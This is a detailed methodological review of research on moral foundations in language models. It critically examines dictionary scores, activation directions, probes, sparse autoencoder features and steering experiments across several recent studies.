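*One Model, Many Morals* scored the scenarios and used the scores to predict the models' judgments. Across 264,897 decisions on translated scenarios, models in four of the six languages were more likely to call an act permissible when the scenario had a higher Care score. On dilemmas written separately in each language, Care did not predict the models' choices in any of them. The paper interprets this difference as unstable weighting of values. But the two analyses measure Care differently. The first scores the words in the scenario, while the second uses people's answers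 to a moral foundations questionnaire. The second also had only 194 dilemmas per language. The results could therefore differ even if Care mattered equally in both sets.

### Comparisons that hold up

When a researcher compares two sets of answers, the errors in the scores matter only if they differ between the sets:

*measured difference* = *real difference* + (*error in set A* − *error in set B*)

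It is therefore safest to compare one model's answers to one task under two conditions. For example, the study of liberal and conservative arguments used the same scenarios, template and 50-word limit for both sets, so a dictionary that overcounts Care should overcount it about equally in both. The direction of a difference is still more reliable than its size, because a dictionary that misses half of the relevant words will probably also miss about half of the difference.

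The errors won't cancel if the condition changes the kind of text the model writes, for example by making it refuse more often. Reporting answer length and the number of refusals for each condition would reveal most such problems. Researchers can also measure something other than text, as Abdulhai and colleagues did when they compared donations under two prompts.

Comparing two models on the same prompts is riskier. One may write bulleted lists and the other short paragraphs, and this difference in format affects the scores on every prompt. Asking both for a single recommendation in one sentence would remove much of the difference, but the results would then apply only to answers in that format.

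A model's absolute moral profile, such as "45% of this model's moral language concerns Care", is much harder to defend because it depends on the dictionary and on the questions. Simmons tested GPT-3.5 on 1,300 short descriptions of acts, each of which people had linked to a single foundation. For each of the five foundations, the model used more of that foundation's words when the act concerned it. This is sensible behaviour, but it means a researcher can raise a model's Purity score just by asking more questions about purity.

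Comparisons between models and people usually give the two different tasks. In another test, Simmons compared GPT-3.5's arguments about 170 everyday situations with rules people had written about them, such as "It's bad to not follow through on your commitments". The model's mix of foundations was further from the human average than a typical person's was. But the people wrote one-line rules, while the model wrote arguments of up to 50 words. A rule with one moral word scores 100% on a single foundation, while a longer argument can spread its moral words over several, so length alone changes the mix. The human average also included each person's own rule, which brought people closer to it. It is hard to say how much of the gap would remain if people had answered the model's prompt at the same length and the average had left out the person being compared.

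## Finding a direction for each foundation inside a model

A model's answers depend on the question, the prompt and the style its developers trained into it, so they are indirect evidence of whether it distinguishes the foundations internally. Yu and colleagues examined activations instead, using most of the existing moral foundations resources. They computed a direction for each foundation from vignettes and tested the directions on comments from the Reddit corpus. They then looked for matching sparse autoencoder features, used MFD 2.0 to check what the features mean, and used the 2023 questionnaire (MFQ-2) to measure the effects of steering. The first version of their paper, from January 2026, studied two models, and a November revision extended the work to 14.

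### Subtracting one average from another

The researchers run every Care vignette through a model and average the activations at one layer. They do the same with the social-norm vignettes, which describe odd but harmless acts. The Care direction at that layer is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

*v* = (mean activation for Care) − (mean activation for social norms)

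*direction* = *v* / |*v*|

This is called a difference-of-means direction. The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as the "You see" opening, but keeps every average difference between them, including those unrelated to morality.

Any other text then gets a score for how far its activation *h* lies along the direction:

*score* = *h* · *direction*

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the steps. Suppose two Care vignettes have the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average (4, 5), and two social-norm vignettes have (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the Care direction is (0.6, 0.8). Six invented Reddit comments would score as follows:

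| Human label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Care | (2, 4) | 4.4 |
| Care | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Care | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Nonmoral | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| Nonmoral | (0, 3) | 2.4 |
| Nonmoral | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

Yu and colleagues measure how far apart two groups of scores are with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other. When the groups are the same size, this is the average gap between scores of the same rank. Here the gaps are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6, so the distance is 0.8. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation, which is also about 0.8, gives a standardised distance of about 1.0. The AUC is .78, because the Care comment has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs.

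If every activation in the example were ten times larger, the raw distance would be 8, but the standardised distance would still be 1.0. Activations do grow in the later layers of these models, and their size varies between models. The January version gave a raw distance of 6.39 for Care in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and called it large, but a raw distance can't be judged without knowing how widely the scores vary.

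### How large the separation is

The 14 models form seven pairs of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to answer requests. The pairs come from Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion) and Qwen3 (30 billion), and Mistral (7 billion).

Yu and colleagues fed the models only the text of the Reddit comments, then used the human labels to split the resulting scores into two groups. For each base model and foundation, they used the layer that separated the groups most. The groups separated in all 35 combinations, with standardised distances from .16 to .71. AUC was always above .55 and Cohen's *d* always above .15. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation, equals the standardised distance when the two groups' score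 distributions have the same shape.

These effects are small to medium by the usual conventions. The table translates some of them, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread. The last column shows how often someone would correctly guess from a comment's score whether it had the label, if half of the comments did.

| Result | Standardised distance | AUC | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the 35 | .16 | .55 | 53% |
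| Loyalty, median base model | .24 | .57 | 55% |
| Authority, median base model | .39 | .61 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of five foundations | .59 | .66 | 62% |
| Purity in Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest | .71 | .69 | 64% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple classifier in the Polish translation study reached AUCs of .77 to .85 on the English Reddit comments, but it had learned from thousands of labelled comments, while the directions came entirely from one-sentence reports of bad behaviour. Even this limited transfer to Reddit arguments is informative. However, the directions are far too weak to label a single comment, and the comments in this test were relatively easy, since the researchers kept only those with one label and high annotator confidence.

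Choosing the best layer inflates the figures. The Wasserstein distance is never negative, so chance differences always push it up. If 100 labelled comments and a much larger comparison group had scores from the same distribution, the standardised distance would still average about .13 at any one layer. Taking the maximum over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would raise it further, though by less than if the layers were independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. With 1,000 labelled comments the average at one layer would be only .04, so how seriously to take a result of .16 depends heavily on how many comments survived the filter.

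Yu and colleagues checked their results with Cohen's *d* and AUC and found almost the same ranking of models and foundations, with correlations of .998 and .975 across the 35 combinations. They calculated both at the layers they had already chosen with the Wasserstein distance, so the check shows that the choice of measure hardly matters but can't detect inflation from the choice of layer. They could test for that inflation by choosing the layer on half of the comments and measuring separation on the other half.

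The direction also points the wrong way at some layers, which the result for the best layer doesn't show. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, comments labelled with a foundation scored lower than the comparison group at 33% of layers, averaged over the five foundations. In the 70-billion-parameter base model, the figure was 25%.

### Care, or morality in general

To show that a model has a separate direction for Care, a test should show that the direction responds more to Care than to other moral content. The main test may not show this, because Yu and colleagues describe its comparison group in three ways: comments without the foundation's label, nonmoral comments, and "Social Norm" posts. The Reddit corpus has no social-norm label, so "Social Norm" is probably a loose name for nonmoral comments. A direction that detected any moral content would separate Care comments well from nonmoral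 comments, but much less well from comments that merely lack the Care label, many of which concern loyalty or purity.

A better test in the same paper compares foundations with each other. The researchers subtracted one foundation's average from another's and checked whether the result separated Reddit comments about the two. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Purity and Authority comments were .82 standard deviations apart, but Loyalty and Authority comments were only .07 apart. Across all 14 models, the distance between Loyalty and Authority ranged from .06 to .27, even at the best layer. Yu and colleagues conclude from the main test that all five foundations have "separable, foundation-specific directions", but this comparison hardly supports that for Loyalty and Authority.

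Reblitz-Richardson found a common moral component with a different method, which was to train a linear probe for each of six foundations to separate moral sentences from their neutral twins and use the probe's weight vector as the direction. In the main model, OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, the six directions had an average pairwise cosine of about .26. Directions built the same way for a matched set of nonmoral concepts averaged .013. A cosine of .26 means that moving one unit along one foundation's direction also moves about a quarter of a unit along another's. The study did not rule out that the shared part is emotional intensity rather than morality.

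The six directions still carry information about particular foundations. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on the two-foundation dilemmas and measured how much of each dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by its two foundations:

*share in the plane* = |projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane|²

The share was 2.7 times as large for the right pair of foundations as for a mismatched pair. Most of each dilemma's direction lay outside the plane. The study interprets this remainder as a representation of the conflict itself, but some of it could be noise. Each foundation's probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers but was trained on only 64 sentences, and a probe that flexible can separate its training data in many different directions.

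Tone could also contribute to the separation on Reddit. If a foundation's vignettes are more negative than the social-norm ones, its direction will include some negativity, and comments that make moral complaints are probably more negative than the rest. The tone check that Yu and colleagues ran on the vignettes rules out negativity as the explanation for all five foundations, but it doesn't show how much tone adds to any one of them. Authority has the most negative vignettes and the strongest median separation on Reddit, while Loyalty has the most positive vignettes and the weakest separation. This is only weak evidence, because with five foundations, both extremes would match by chance one time in 20. Comparing labelled and unlabelled comments of similar tone and length would show whether tone contributes.

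With only violations in the vignettes and no separate poles in the Reddit labels, this test also can't tell kindness from cruelty. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, built their directions for a Llama 3.1 model from both poles:

*Care vector* = (mean activation for Care virtue) − (mean activation for Care vice)

Their sentences come in pairs with the same opening. In one pair, set at an animal shelter, someone either expresses compassion by volunteering or apathy by ignoring the animals' needs. Both sentences are about Care, so the subtraction removes that shared topic and leaves the difference between its poles. This vector therefore measures something different from the one from the vignettes, although a reader could easily call both "the Care direction".

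Hu and colleagues wrote each ending around keywords from MFD 2.0 or its Chinese counterpart. A vector built from such pairs may partly represent the keywords, and testing it on sentences with the same keywords wouldn't reveal this. To look for something more abstract, they trained probes in one language and tested them in the other. For Care, probes trained on Chinese did better on English than the reverse, by about 28 percentage points. For the virtue side of Purity, probes trained on English did better on Chinese than the reverse, by about 30 points. Hu and colleagues attribute these gaps to culture, for example to a broader Confucian idea of benevolence. The gaps could also come from the probes' fixed cut-off. If Chinese sentences all shift the scores slightly, a good direction can have poor accuracy in one language. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so measuring it would distinguish between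 the two explanations.

### Which layers matter

*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025) found that linear methods could decode the foundations from the activations of several mid-sized models, most accurately in the middle layers. Activations from those layers also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be.

They then compared the models with human brain activity, using representational similarity analysis. This method measures how different the responses to each pair of items are in the brain and in the model, then checks whether the same pairs are similar in both. The middle layers matched best with the posterior cingulate cortex, a region near the back of the brain's midline. They see this as a sign that people and models organise moral content alike. Such a match can also arise if both respond to something else that varies between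 the items, such as how emotional or concrete they are.

Other methods point to other layers. In most of the models Yu and colleagues tested, Reddit comments were most separated near the end of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the best matches with sparse autoencoder features came at layer 15, and the team used layer 14 to test steering's side effects. Hu and colleagues' ten-way probe, trained to name both foundation and pole, was most accurate at layer 17, at 65.6% compared with 10% for guessing.

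These results are compatible. A label can be easiest to read late in the network, after the model has finished processing the text, while steering has to happen earlier so that later layers can act on it. The best layer for Care therefore depends on whether a researcher is reading the label or steering the model, and it also varies by model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the test of side effects used layer 3 of 28.

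### What instruction tuning changes

Yu and colleagues compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version to see how further training changes the directions. Separation increased for Care in Llama-3.1-8B (by .35) and for Purity in Mistral-7B (by .25). It fell for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by .09 to .34. The larger Qwen models mostly showed smaller decreases, and Llama-3.1-70B changed by no more than .14 on any foundation. Tuning also made the Llama directions more consistent across layers. The share of layers where they pointed the wrong way fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model.

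The comparison is biased towards finding decreases. The researchers measured both versions at the layer where the base model scored highest, to avoid mistaking a shift to another layer for a change in the representation. But that layer was chosen partly because chance raised the base model's score there, and the tuned version won't get the same boost. Even if tuning only added random variation at each layer, the tuned model would usually score lower at the base model's best layer.

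The increases in Llama and Mistral occurred despite this, so they are more convincing than the decreases in Qwen. Comparing each version at its own best layer gives a similar pattern for Llama and Mistral, while the tuned Qwen2.5 models have peaks lower than or similar to those of their base models. Some of the decrease in Qwen is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

All seven base models separated the foundations to some extent before any instruction tuning, so instruction tuning can't be the original source of the directions. Yu and colleagues say that the moral structure comes from predicting text and that later training reorganizes it. The first claim is well supported if "structure" means the modest separation in the table above.

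### Looking for the foundations among sparse features

A foundation direction is an average over more than 200 vignettes, so it could mix several things that a model treats separately. To decompose the directions, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which were publicly available for only four of the models. The autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each have about 131,000 features, of which about 64 are active for any one token. At every fourth layer, they computed the cosine between each feature's direction and the foundation direction, and kept the ten features with the highest cosines.

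In the Llama models, the top features matched the foundation directions clearly better than a random baseline. But with so many features, some will partly align with any direction by chance. If the features' directions are spread evenly through Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the ten features closest to a random direction have cosines with it averaging about .06. A fair baseline would use these ten best matches. Yu and colleagues describe their baseline only as the expected alignment with an arbitrary direction, which could mean the average over the ten best matches or the much lower average over all features.

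A high cosine also doesn't show what a feature responds to, so the researchers ran 50,000 web documents through the models and collected the 40 texts that activated each feature most strongly. They gave excerpts to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, along with definitions of the foundations. They told it to describe the pattern neutrally first, cite the excerpts it relied on, and assign a foundation only if the evidence was strong. Three psychologists and two computer science students then reviewed the features that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8% of the assignments.

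Some of the descriptions are convincing. One Llama feature responds to graphic accounts of suffering and atrocity, and one Qwen feature to definitions of empathy and compassion. Many others are about subjects loosely connected with a foundation:

| Model | Foundation assigned | GPT-5.1's description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Authority | assistants and assistant job titles |
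| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Authority | polite, expert-style answers to questions |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fairness | the strength and quality of scientific studies |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Care | low-calorie, nutrient-rich food |
| Qwen3-30B base | Authority | the founding of institutions |

An article on "assistant professors" involves a hierarchy, but no one reading it would think that anybody had obeyed or defied an authority. The label is defensible under the definitions the reviewers used, which include leadership and tradition, but it is weak evidence that the model has a component for moral concern about authority. The reviewers also checked only features to which GPT-5.1 had assigned a foundation, so they could correct wrong assignments but not find features that GPT-5.1 had missed.

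Yu and colleagues give feature 90260 at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their example of a Care feature for emotional distress, but their own table lists it under Authority, as a feature for organisational management systems. Two features appear under the same layer and number in the lists for the base and tuned Llama models. With 131,000 possible numbers, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the researchers probably used one autoencoder for both models. GPT-5.1 described one of these shared features as children's vulnerability and protection in the base model, but as graphic suffering in the tuned model. Either instruction tuning changed what activates the feature, or the description depends heavily on which 40 texts GPT-5.1 sees.

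Yu and colleagues set out to use MFD 2.0 as an independent check, by testing whether the selected features lay close to the vectors of a foundation's dictionary words. In the reported results, they instead highlight words in GPT-5.1's descriptions of the features that overlap with the dictionary, such as "health, safety" for a Care feature. This is a weaker check because it compares the dictionary with GPT-5.1's wording, not with the model's features. GPT-5.1 had just received definitions containing words such as "kindness", "cruelty" and "justice", so some overlap was almost guaranteed.

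No feature in any of the four models received a confident Loyalty label. Yu and colleagues suggest that too few of the 50,000 documents were about loyalty, which is plausible, since ordinary web pages discuss government and health much more than betrayal.

### Pushing a model along a direction

Even a direction that separates comments perfectly might play no part in the model's answers. To test for an effect, Yu and colleagues added each foundation direction to the activations while the model processed an MFQ-2 item, just before it would produce its rating. They set the size of the push, *α*, as a fraction *ρ* of the average activation length at that layer:

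*h′* = *h* + *α* × *direction*, where *α* = *ρ* × (average length of *h*)

They used values of *ρ* from −0.20 to +0.20. Positive values should make the model rate the foundation's items higher, and negative values lower. Instead of asking the model to write a number, the researchers took its probabilities for the five answers and calculated the expected rating:

*rating* = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + 3 × *p*(3) + 4 × *p*(4) + 5 × *p*(5)

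For each layer, they fitted a straight line to the change in the foundation's score as *ρ* increased. They then selected the layer with the steepest positive slope per unit of *α* among those where the line fitted well (an *R*² of at least .90). At least one layer met these conditions in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The two exceptions were Care and Authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3.

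A straight line is less impressive than it seems. For a small push, the change in almost any smooth output is roughly

*change in rating* ≈ *α* × (*g* · *direction*)

where *g* is the gradient, which records how the rating responds to each number in the activation. Nearly every direction has some overlap with *g*, so nearly every direction produces a straight line. About half of random directions would slope upwards at any given layer, and the search covered every layer in the model. A random direction would therefore have a good chance of passing too. The informative question is whether the foundation directions produce steeper slopes than random ones of the same length, and the steering results don't include that comparison.

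The slopes vary widely. Llama-3.1-8B had a slope of 0.41 as a base model and 1.42 after instruction tuning, and Mistral-7B had 0.13 and 2.62. At the largest push, *ρ* = 0.20, these slopes change the score by about 0.08, 0.28, 0.03 and 0.52 points on the five-point scale. A few words in the prompt can change the scores more. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave models personas that favoured either Care and Fairness or the other three foundations. Switching personas moved the scores by a third to half of the scale's full range in the three models that answered the questionnaire attentively.

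#### Does the target foundation move alone?

Yu and colleagues report how much steering along the Care direction changes the Care score. This result would look just as good if steering raised every rating by the same amount. To rule that out, a study needs to report the scores for the other four foundations each time it steers the model.

Andersen and Dichas found this problem when they steered along directions built from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The whole profile flattened, and no foundation moved selectively. Their result shows why one score isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the vignette directions fail in the same way, because one pair gives a much noisier direction than 200 vignettes.

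Their work also shows a weakness of expected ratings, which both studies use. The formula returns a plausible number even if the item has no effect on the model's answer. Three of the six models that Andersen and Dichas tested failed a check with two control items that have obvious answers, although their averages could look close to human ones. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, passed with 99% probability on the normal scale but only 30% when the answers were reversed, so it seems to have responded more to the position of the numbers than to their meaning. A steering experiment could include the control items and a reversed scale with little extra work.

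The Fairness result is also harder to interpret because the researchers average the MFQ-2 scores for Equality and Proportionality. Pushing the model along the Fairness direction could raise one score and lower the other, which the average would not show.

#### Steering with features

The researchers also steered with the features themselves. For each foundation, they added up the directions of the ten closest features and scaled the sum to a length of 1. Across four models and five foundations, this combined direction produced a steeper slope than the original one in 17 of 20 comparisons, often by a wide margin.

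Surprisingly, features chosen for their resemblance to a direction work better than the direction itself. Yu and colleagues suggest that the average direction mixes moral components with the social-norm baseline, and that the features recover those components. Another possible explanation is that feature steering may disturb the model more in general. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, feature steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by up to 3.45 percentage points, while steering with whole directions lowered it by no more than 0.6. In the other three models, feature steering lowered scores by at most 1.3 points, so disturbance can't easily explain all 17 results.

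Pushing along the top Loyalty features raised Llama's Loyalty score, yet GPT-5.1 couldn't confidently connect any of them with loyalty. A feature can therefore change a model's answers to a foundation's questions even when it's unclear what the feature represents.

#### Side effects

Across 11 models, steering with the whole direction lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.25 points within the main range of strengths. At twice that strength, two of the base models lost about five points. Yu and colleagues take these results as evidence that moderate steering leaves general ability intact, and the results support that conclusion for most models.

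The tuned Qwen3 is an exception, because it scored only 26.45% before any steering. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so steering had little room to lower the score. The base version scored 76.25%, and instruction tuning can hardly have destroyed that much knowledge. More likely, reading answers from the probabilities doesn't work for this model, perhaps because it begins its replies differently. If so, its questionnaire ratings are doubtful too, since they use the same method. This may be why it accounts for both of the steering failures out of 70.

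The unsteered scores also differ between the paper's two MMLU tables. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 62.90% in the table for whole directions and 65.20% in the one for features, although the questions were supposed to be the same and the scoring involves no randomness. This gap is larger than most of the changes attributed to steering, so scores can be compared safely only within a table. The researchers did not test whether steering changes refusals, bias or toxic language, none of which MMLU measures.

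#### Why tuned and base models respond differently

Instruction tuning made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral easier to steer but made the Qwen models harder to steer. The base Qwen models had slopes two to four times as steep as the tuned ones. Yu and colleagues connect these differences to the changes in separation, which also increased in Llama and Mistral and decreased in Qwen.

In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a related pattern in how models respond to the same event described in different moral terms. A linear probe could already detect the framing in the base model, but the framing had no causal effect on the model's judgment. After instruction tuning, the same representation did affect the judgment, and it was 8.4 times as closely aligned with the part of the activations that determined that judgment. This would explain the Llama and Mistral results well, but it fits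 the Qwen results poorly because the Qwen base models responded more.

For Qwen, the cause may be the rating scale. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer 4 or 5, and steering multiplies the odds of 5 by 2.7. The expected rating rises by about 0.23. If the model was 99% sure of 4, the same steering raises the expected rating by less than 0.02. A tuned model that has become very confident in its answers will therefore look hard to steer, even if the direction affects the odds as much as before. Measuring the change in odds instead of expected rating would remove this effect.

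#### Other questionnaires

If steering changes a model's moral outlook and not just its answers to MFQ-2, it should also affect related measures. Yu and colleagues tested this with a direction running from Authority to Care. They predicted that steering towards Care would raise the model's scores for universalism and benevolence, and lower its scores for tradition and conformity, on a 21-item questionnaire about personal values. They also predicted that the model would describe itself as more liberal.

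For the values, 64 of 84 results (76%) had the predicted sign. This is good evidence that steering does more than make the model choose higher numbers, because the scoring first subtracts each model's average rating. But the 84 results are far from independent, because two of the six outcomes are broader scores that include the other four, and the signs for each model tend to be right or wrong together. Four models had every sign right, including the one for politics, and the base version of Mistral had every sign wrong.

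On the political question, only 4 of the 14 models moved in the predicted direction, fewer than the half expected by chance. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write that steering recovers the known link between conservatism and the binding foundations. They attribute the weak result to the noise of a single question and to training that discourages tuned models from taking political positions. The second explanation fits the tuned Qwen2.5 models, whose answers didn't move, but not the base versions of Llama, which have had no such training and whose answers became slightly more conservative when they were steered towards Care.

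## What separable directions show about a model's values

Researchers have found a direction for every foundation they looked for, and it is tempting to conclude that language models hold the foundations as internal categories. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The compared texts differ in foundation, and not merely in topic, emotion or wording.
2. The direction also works on texts from another source.
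3. The model uses the direction to produce its answers.
4. The directions are arranged as the theory predicts.

Reblitz-Richardson provides evidence on all four, from a study designed to measure how the foundation directions relate to each other.

### Six probes and the angles between them

For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 32 of the 40 Claude-written sentence pairs and tested it on the other eight. The probe had to distinguish the moral sentences from their neutral counterparts, using activations averaged over all the tokens at a layer. The models all belong to the OLMo family from the research institute Ai2.

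In the main model, every foundation's probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one of the 16 layers, and none fell below 87.5% in any layer. But each foundation had only 16 test sentences, so a probe with a true accuracy of about 79% could still score 100%.

The study focuses on the angles between the six directions. Cosines near 1 would mean that the model has a single detector of moral content, and cosines near 0 would mean that the directions are unrelated. The average cosine was .26, so the directions are distinct but overlap, which Reblitz-Richardson calls "integration". The larger OLMo models gave similar results.

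To judge whether .26 is high, the study built directions for six nonmoral concepts: sentiment, style, grammaticality, tense, grammatical number and topic. When each concept had its own neutral counterparts, the average cosine between directions was .013. When all six shared one set of 40 neutral statements, it was .53.

The jump occurs because both directions start from the same neutral point. If the average activations for two concepts and for the neutral set are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the lines from the neutral point to the two concepts meet at 60 degrees. The cosine of 60 degrees is .5, so two concepts with nothing in common look half aligned. Yu and colleagues subtracted the same social-norm average from every foundation to compute their vignette directions, so those directions have this problem.

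The neutral twins avoid the problem, so the .26 reflects something that the foundations share. But .013 is a weak baseline, because tense and topic have no reason to overlap, whereas the six foundations all belong to one subject. Six kinds of injury, each with its own neutral twins, would probably overlap too. A comparison with six branches of one nonmoral subject would show whether .26 is unusual.

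The size of the overlap also depends on the method. At the first layer, the average cosine was .22 for the probes' directions but .41 when Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the neutral average from the moral one. The figure of .26 therefore can't be taken as the amount by which the foundations overlap in the model.

### The directions during training

Ai2 published early versions of the main model, saved every 1,000 training steps. Reblitz-Richardson trained the six probes on each of them.

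| Training step | Mean cosine | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .06 | .51 |
| 1,000 | .18 | .73 |
| 2,000 | .31 | .87 |
| 5,000 | .34 | .97 |
| 36,000 | .29 | .96 to .98 |

Probes score at chance on the untrained model, so what they detect in the trained model doesn't come from the architecture alone. The model learned it quickly from text.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement of the directions settles well before accuracy stops improving. The table gives that little support, because the cosine peaks at step 5,000, when accuracy has also reached its plateau. Some of the early rise may not concern morality at all. A probe that can't tell moral from neutral sentences has a nearly random direction, and random directions are almost at right angles. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the cosines of two estimated directions with the true ones, and the errors are unrelated, then

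*measured cosine* ≈ *true cosine* × *r*₁ × *r*₂

With both at .5, a true cosine of .34 would appear as .085, so the measured cosine would rise as the probes became more reliable, even if the true overlap never changed. The later fall from .34 to .29 is harder to explain this way, because accuracy hardly changed. The model may have slowly learned to represent the foundations in more distinct directions.

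### Topic, wording and emotion

Neutral twins control for topic better than any other material in this field. For example, the twin of a Loyalty sentence about a football club is also about a football club.

The sentence pairs control less well for wording, because only the neutral sentences had to avoid moral keywords. A program that only looked for moral words might separate the two kinds of sentence well. The probes already scored at least 94% at the first layer, where activations still depend heavily on individual words. Running MFD 2.0 on the same pairs would show how much of the accuracy requires a language model.

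The shared component could be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this gap. The nonmoral set included sentiment as only one of its six concepts, so it can't show whether several emotional subjects would overlap. The study lacks a control that pairs emotional but nonmoral sentences, such as ones about grief or a narrow escape, with neutral versions. A simpler first test would be to remove the sentiment direction that the study already has and measure the six cosines again. If they fell close to zero, the shared component would be mostly emotion.

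The task also only required the probes to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not to distinguish between foundations. A Care probe could score 100% on the Care pairs and do nearly as well on the Loyalty pairs. Testing each probe on the other five foundations' pairs would show how specific it is to its own foundation.

A clustering test gives a further reason to doubt the word "categories". Reblitz-Richardson used clustering programs to sort the 7-billion-parameter model's activations for the moral sentences, without giving the programs the foundation labels. The study then compared the resulting groups with the foundations using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a random match and 1 for a perfect one. The best layer scored .032. So although a trained probe can find the foundations in the activations, the activations don't naturally fall into those groups. They may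 group by setting or sentence structure instead.

### Texts from another source

Reblitz-Richardson tested the directions on dilemmas written as short narratives. Each foundation's direction scored the dilemma higher than its neutral version in over 95% of pairs. But Claude wrote the dilemmas too, and the test again measures only whether a text has moral content.

The probes' cut-offs carried over much less well than their directions. With the cut-offs learned from the original sentences, the Authority and Loyalty probes did little better than chance on the dilemmas, because the change in style had shifted all the scores. Anyone using a probe to label a chatbot's answers would first need to set a new cut-off on labelled answers.

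The human-written vignettes are a harder test. Their directions aligned only slightly with those from the sentence pairs, but all six cosines were positive, and the study treats this as evidence that the directions reflect the model rather than one dataset. It reports cosines only for matching foundations, such as Care with Care. If moral sentences from both sources share a general component, the Care direction from one would also have a positive cosine with the Loyalty direction from the other. To establish that the alignment is specific to each foundation, the study would need to show that matching foundations align better than mismatched ones.

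The study also reports that "integration" reappears in the vignettes, where the six directions had an average cosine of .62 at one layer. It attributes the high average to the small sample. A likelier cause is that this test used one neutral baseline for all six foundations, which made a positive average almost certain and can produce a cosine of about .5 even between unrelated concepts.

The Reddit results are better evidence, because people wrote the comments for their own purposes and other people labelled them. The vignette directions carried over to those comments, but weakly. The evidence for carry-over is reasonable for moral content in general, weaker for Care and Purity as separate foundations, and poor for the difference between Loyalty and Authority, which the directions barely distinguished.

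### Whether the model uses the directions

One way to test for use is to delete a direction *d*, of length 1, from the activations while the model runs:

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

In an appendix, Reblitz-Richardson tested the effects of deleting and adding each foundation's direction in the 7-billion-parameter model, using 48 prompts. Deleting a direction harmed the model's continuations for that foundation more than for the others, and the gap widened from .12 at layer 4 to .32 at layer 14. Adding a direction had the opposite effect, which grew with the amount added.

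Comparing the target foundation with the others improves on steering experiments that report only the target's score. But the study didn't delete or add random directions for comparison, and it describes these checks as preliminary. The largest effects also came from pushes so strong that the activations no longer resembled normal ones.

Better controls would still not show what the model uses the direction for. If researchers found and deleted a direction for football, the model would probably get worse at continuing match reports because it had lost information about the subject. That would not show a change in its values. To show that a Loyalty direction matters to moral judgment, an experiment has to measure judgments, such as whether the model calls a betrayal wrong, while keeping the subject of the text constant. Konrad and colleagues found that information about moral framing can be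 readable in a model without affecting its judgment.

#### Neurons labelled by their descriptions

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, looked at individual neurons instead of directions. They gave the model 54 moral prompts, 31 of them versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people means that one other person dies. They used Transluce, an interpretability platform with an automatically generated description of each neuron, to record which neurons were unusually active. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "fairness", "harm" or "duty", and removed 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an unrelated sense.

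About 5% of the listed neurons were ethics-related in every set of prompts. In the trolley problems, they made up about 20% of the ten most active neurons. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third in the trolley problems and ninth in the other prompts.

This method applies a moral dictionary to descriptions of neurons, so it has a dictionary's weaknesses. The word list covers Care and Fairness fairly well, but it has no entry for loyalty, betrayal, authority, obedience, purity or disgust, so a neuron described as responding to treason would not count. When the researchers classified groups of neurons, they even listed "religious", "faith" and "church" as words about the situation. The 5% therefore can't be the share of neurons related to morality across all five foundations.

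The activity data also cover the whole conversation, including the model's reply, and don't show which word activated a neuron. A neuron may rank high because the model had just written "ethical dilemma", not because it helped the model decide.

Dasdan and colleagues distinguish four things that an audit can measure: how common ethics-related activity is, how highly it ranks, what the model answers, and what causes the answer. They measure the first three and leave the fourth to experiments that change the activity. A low share of ethics-related activity doesn't show that ethics plays a small part, because neurons without moral words in their descriptions could be involved in ethical processing. A neuron may also rank highly without affecting the verdict.

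### The individualizing and binding groups

The fourth premise concerns the theory's division of the foundations into an individualizing group (Care and Fairness) and a binding group (Loyalty, Authority and Purity). Reblitz-Richardson added Liberty to the individualizing group and checked whether directions had higher cosine similarity within groups than between them. At layer 7, the average was .265 within groups and .260 between them.

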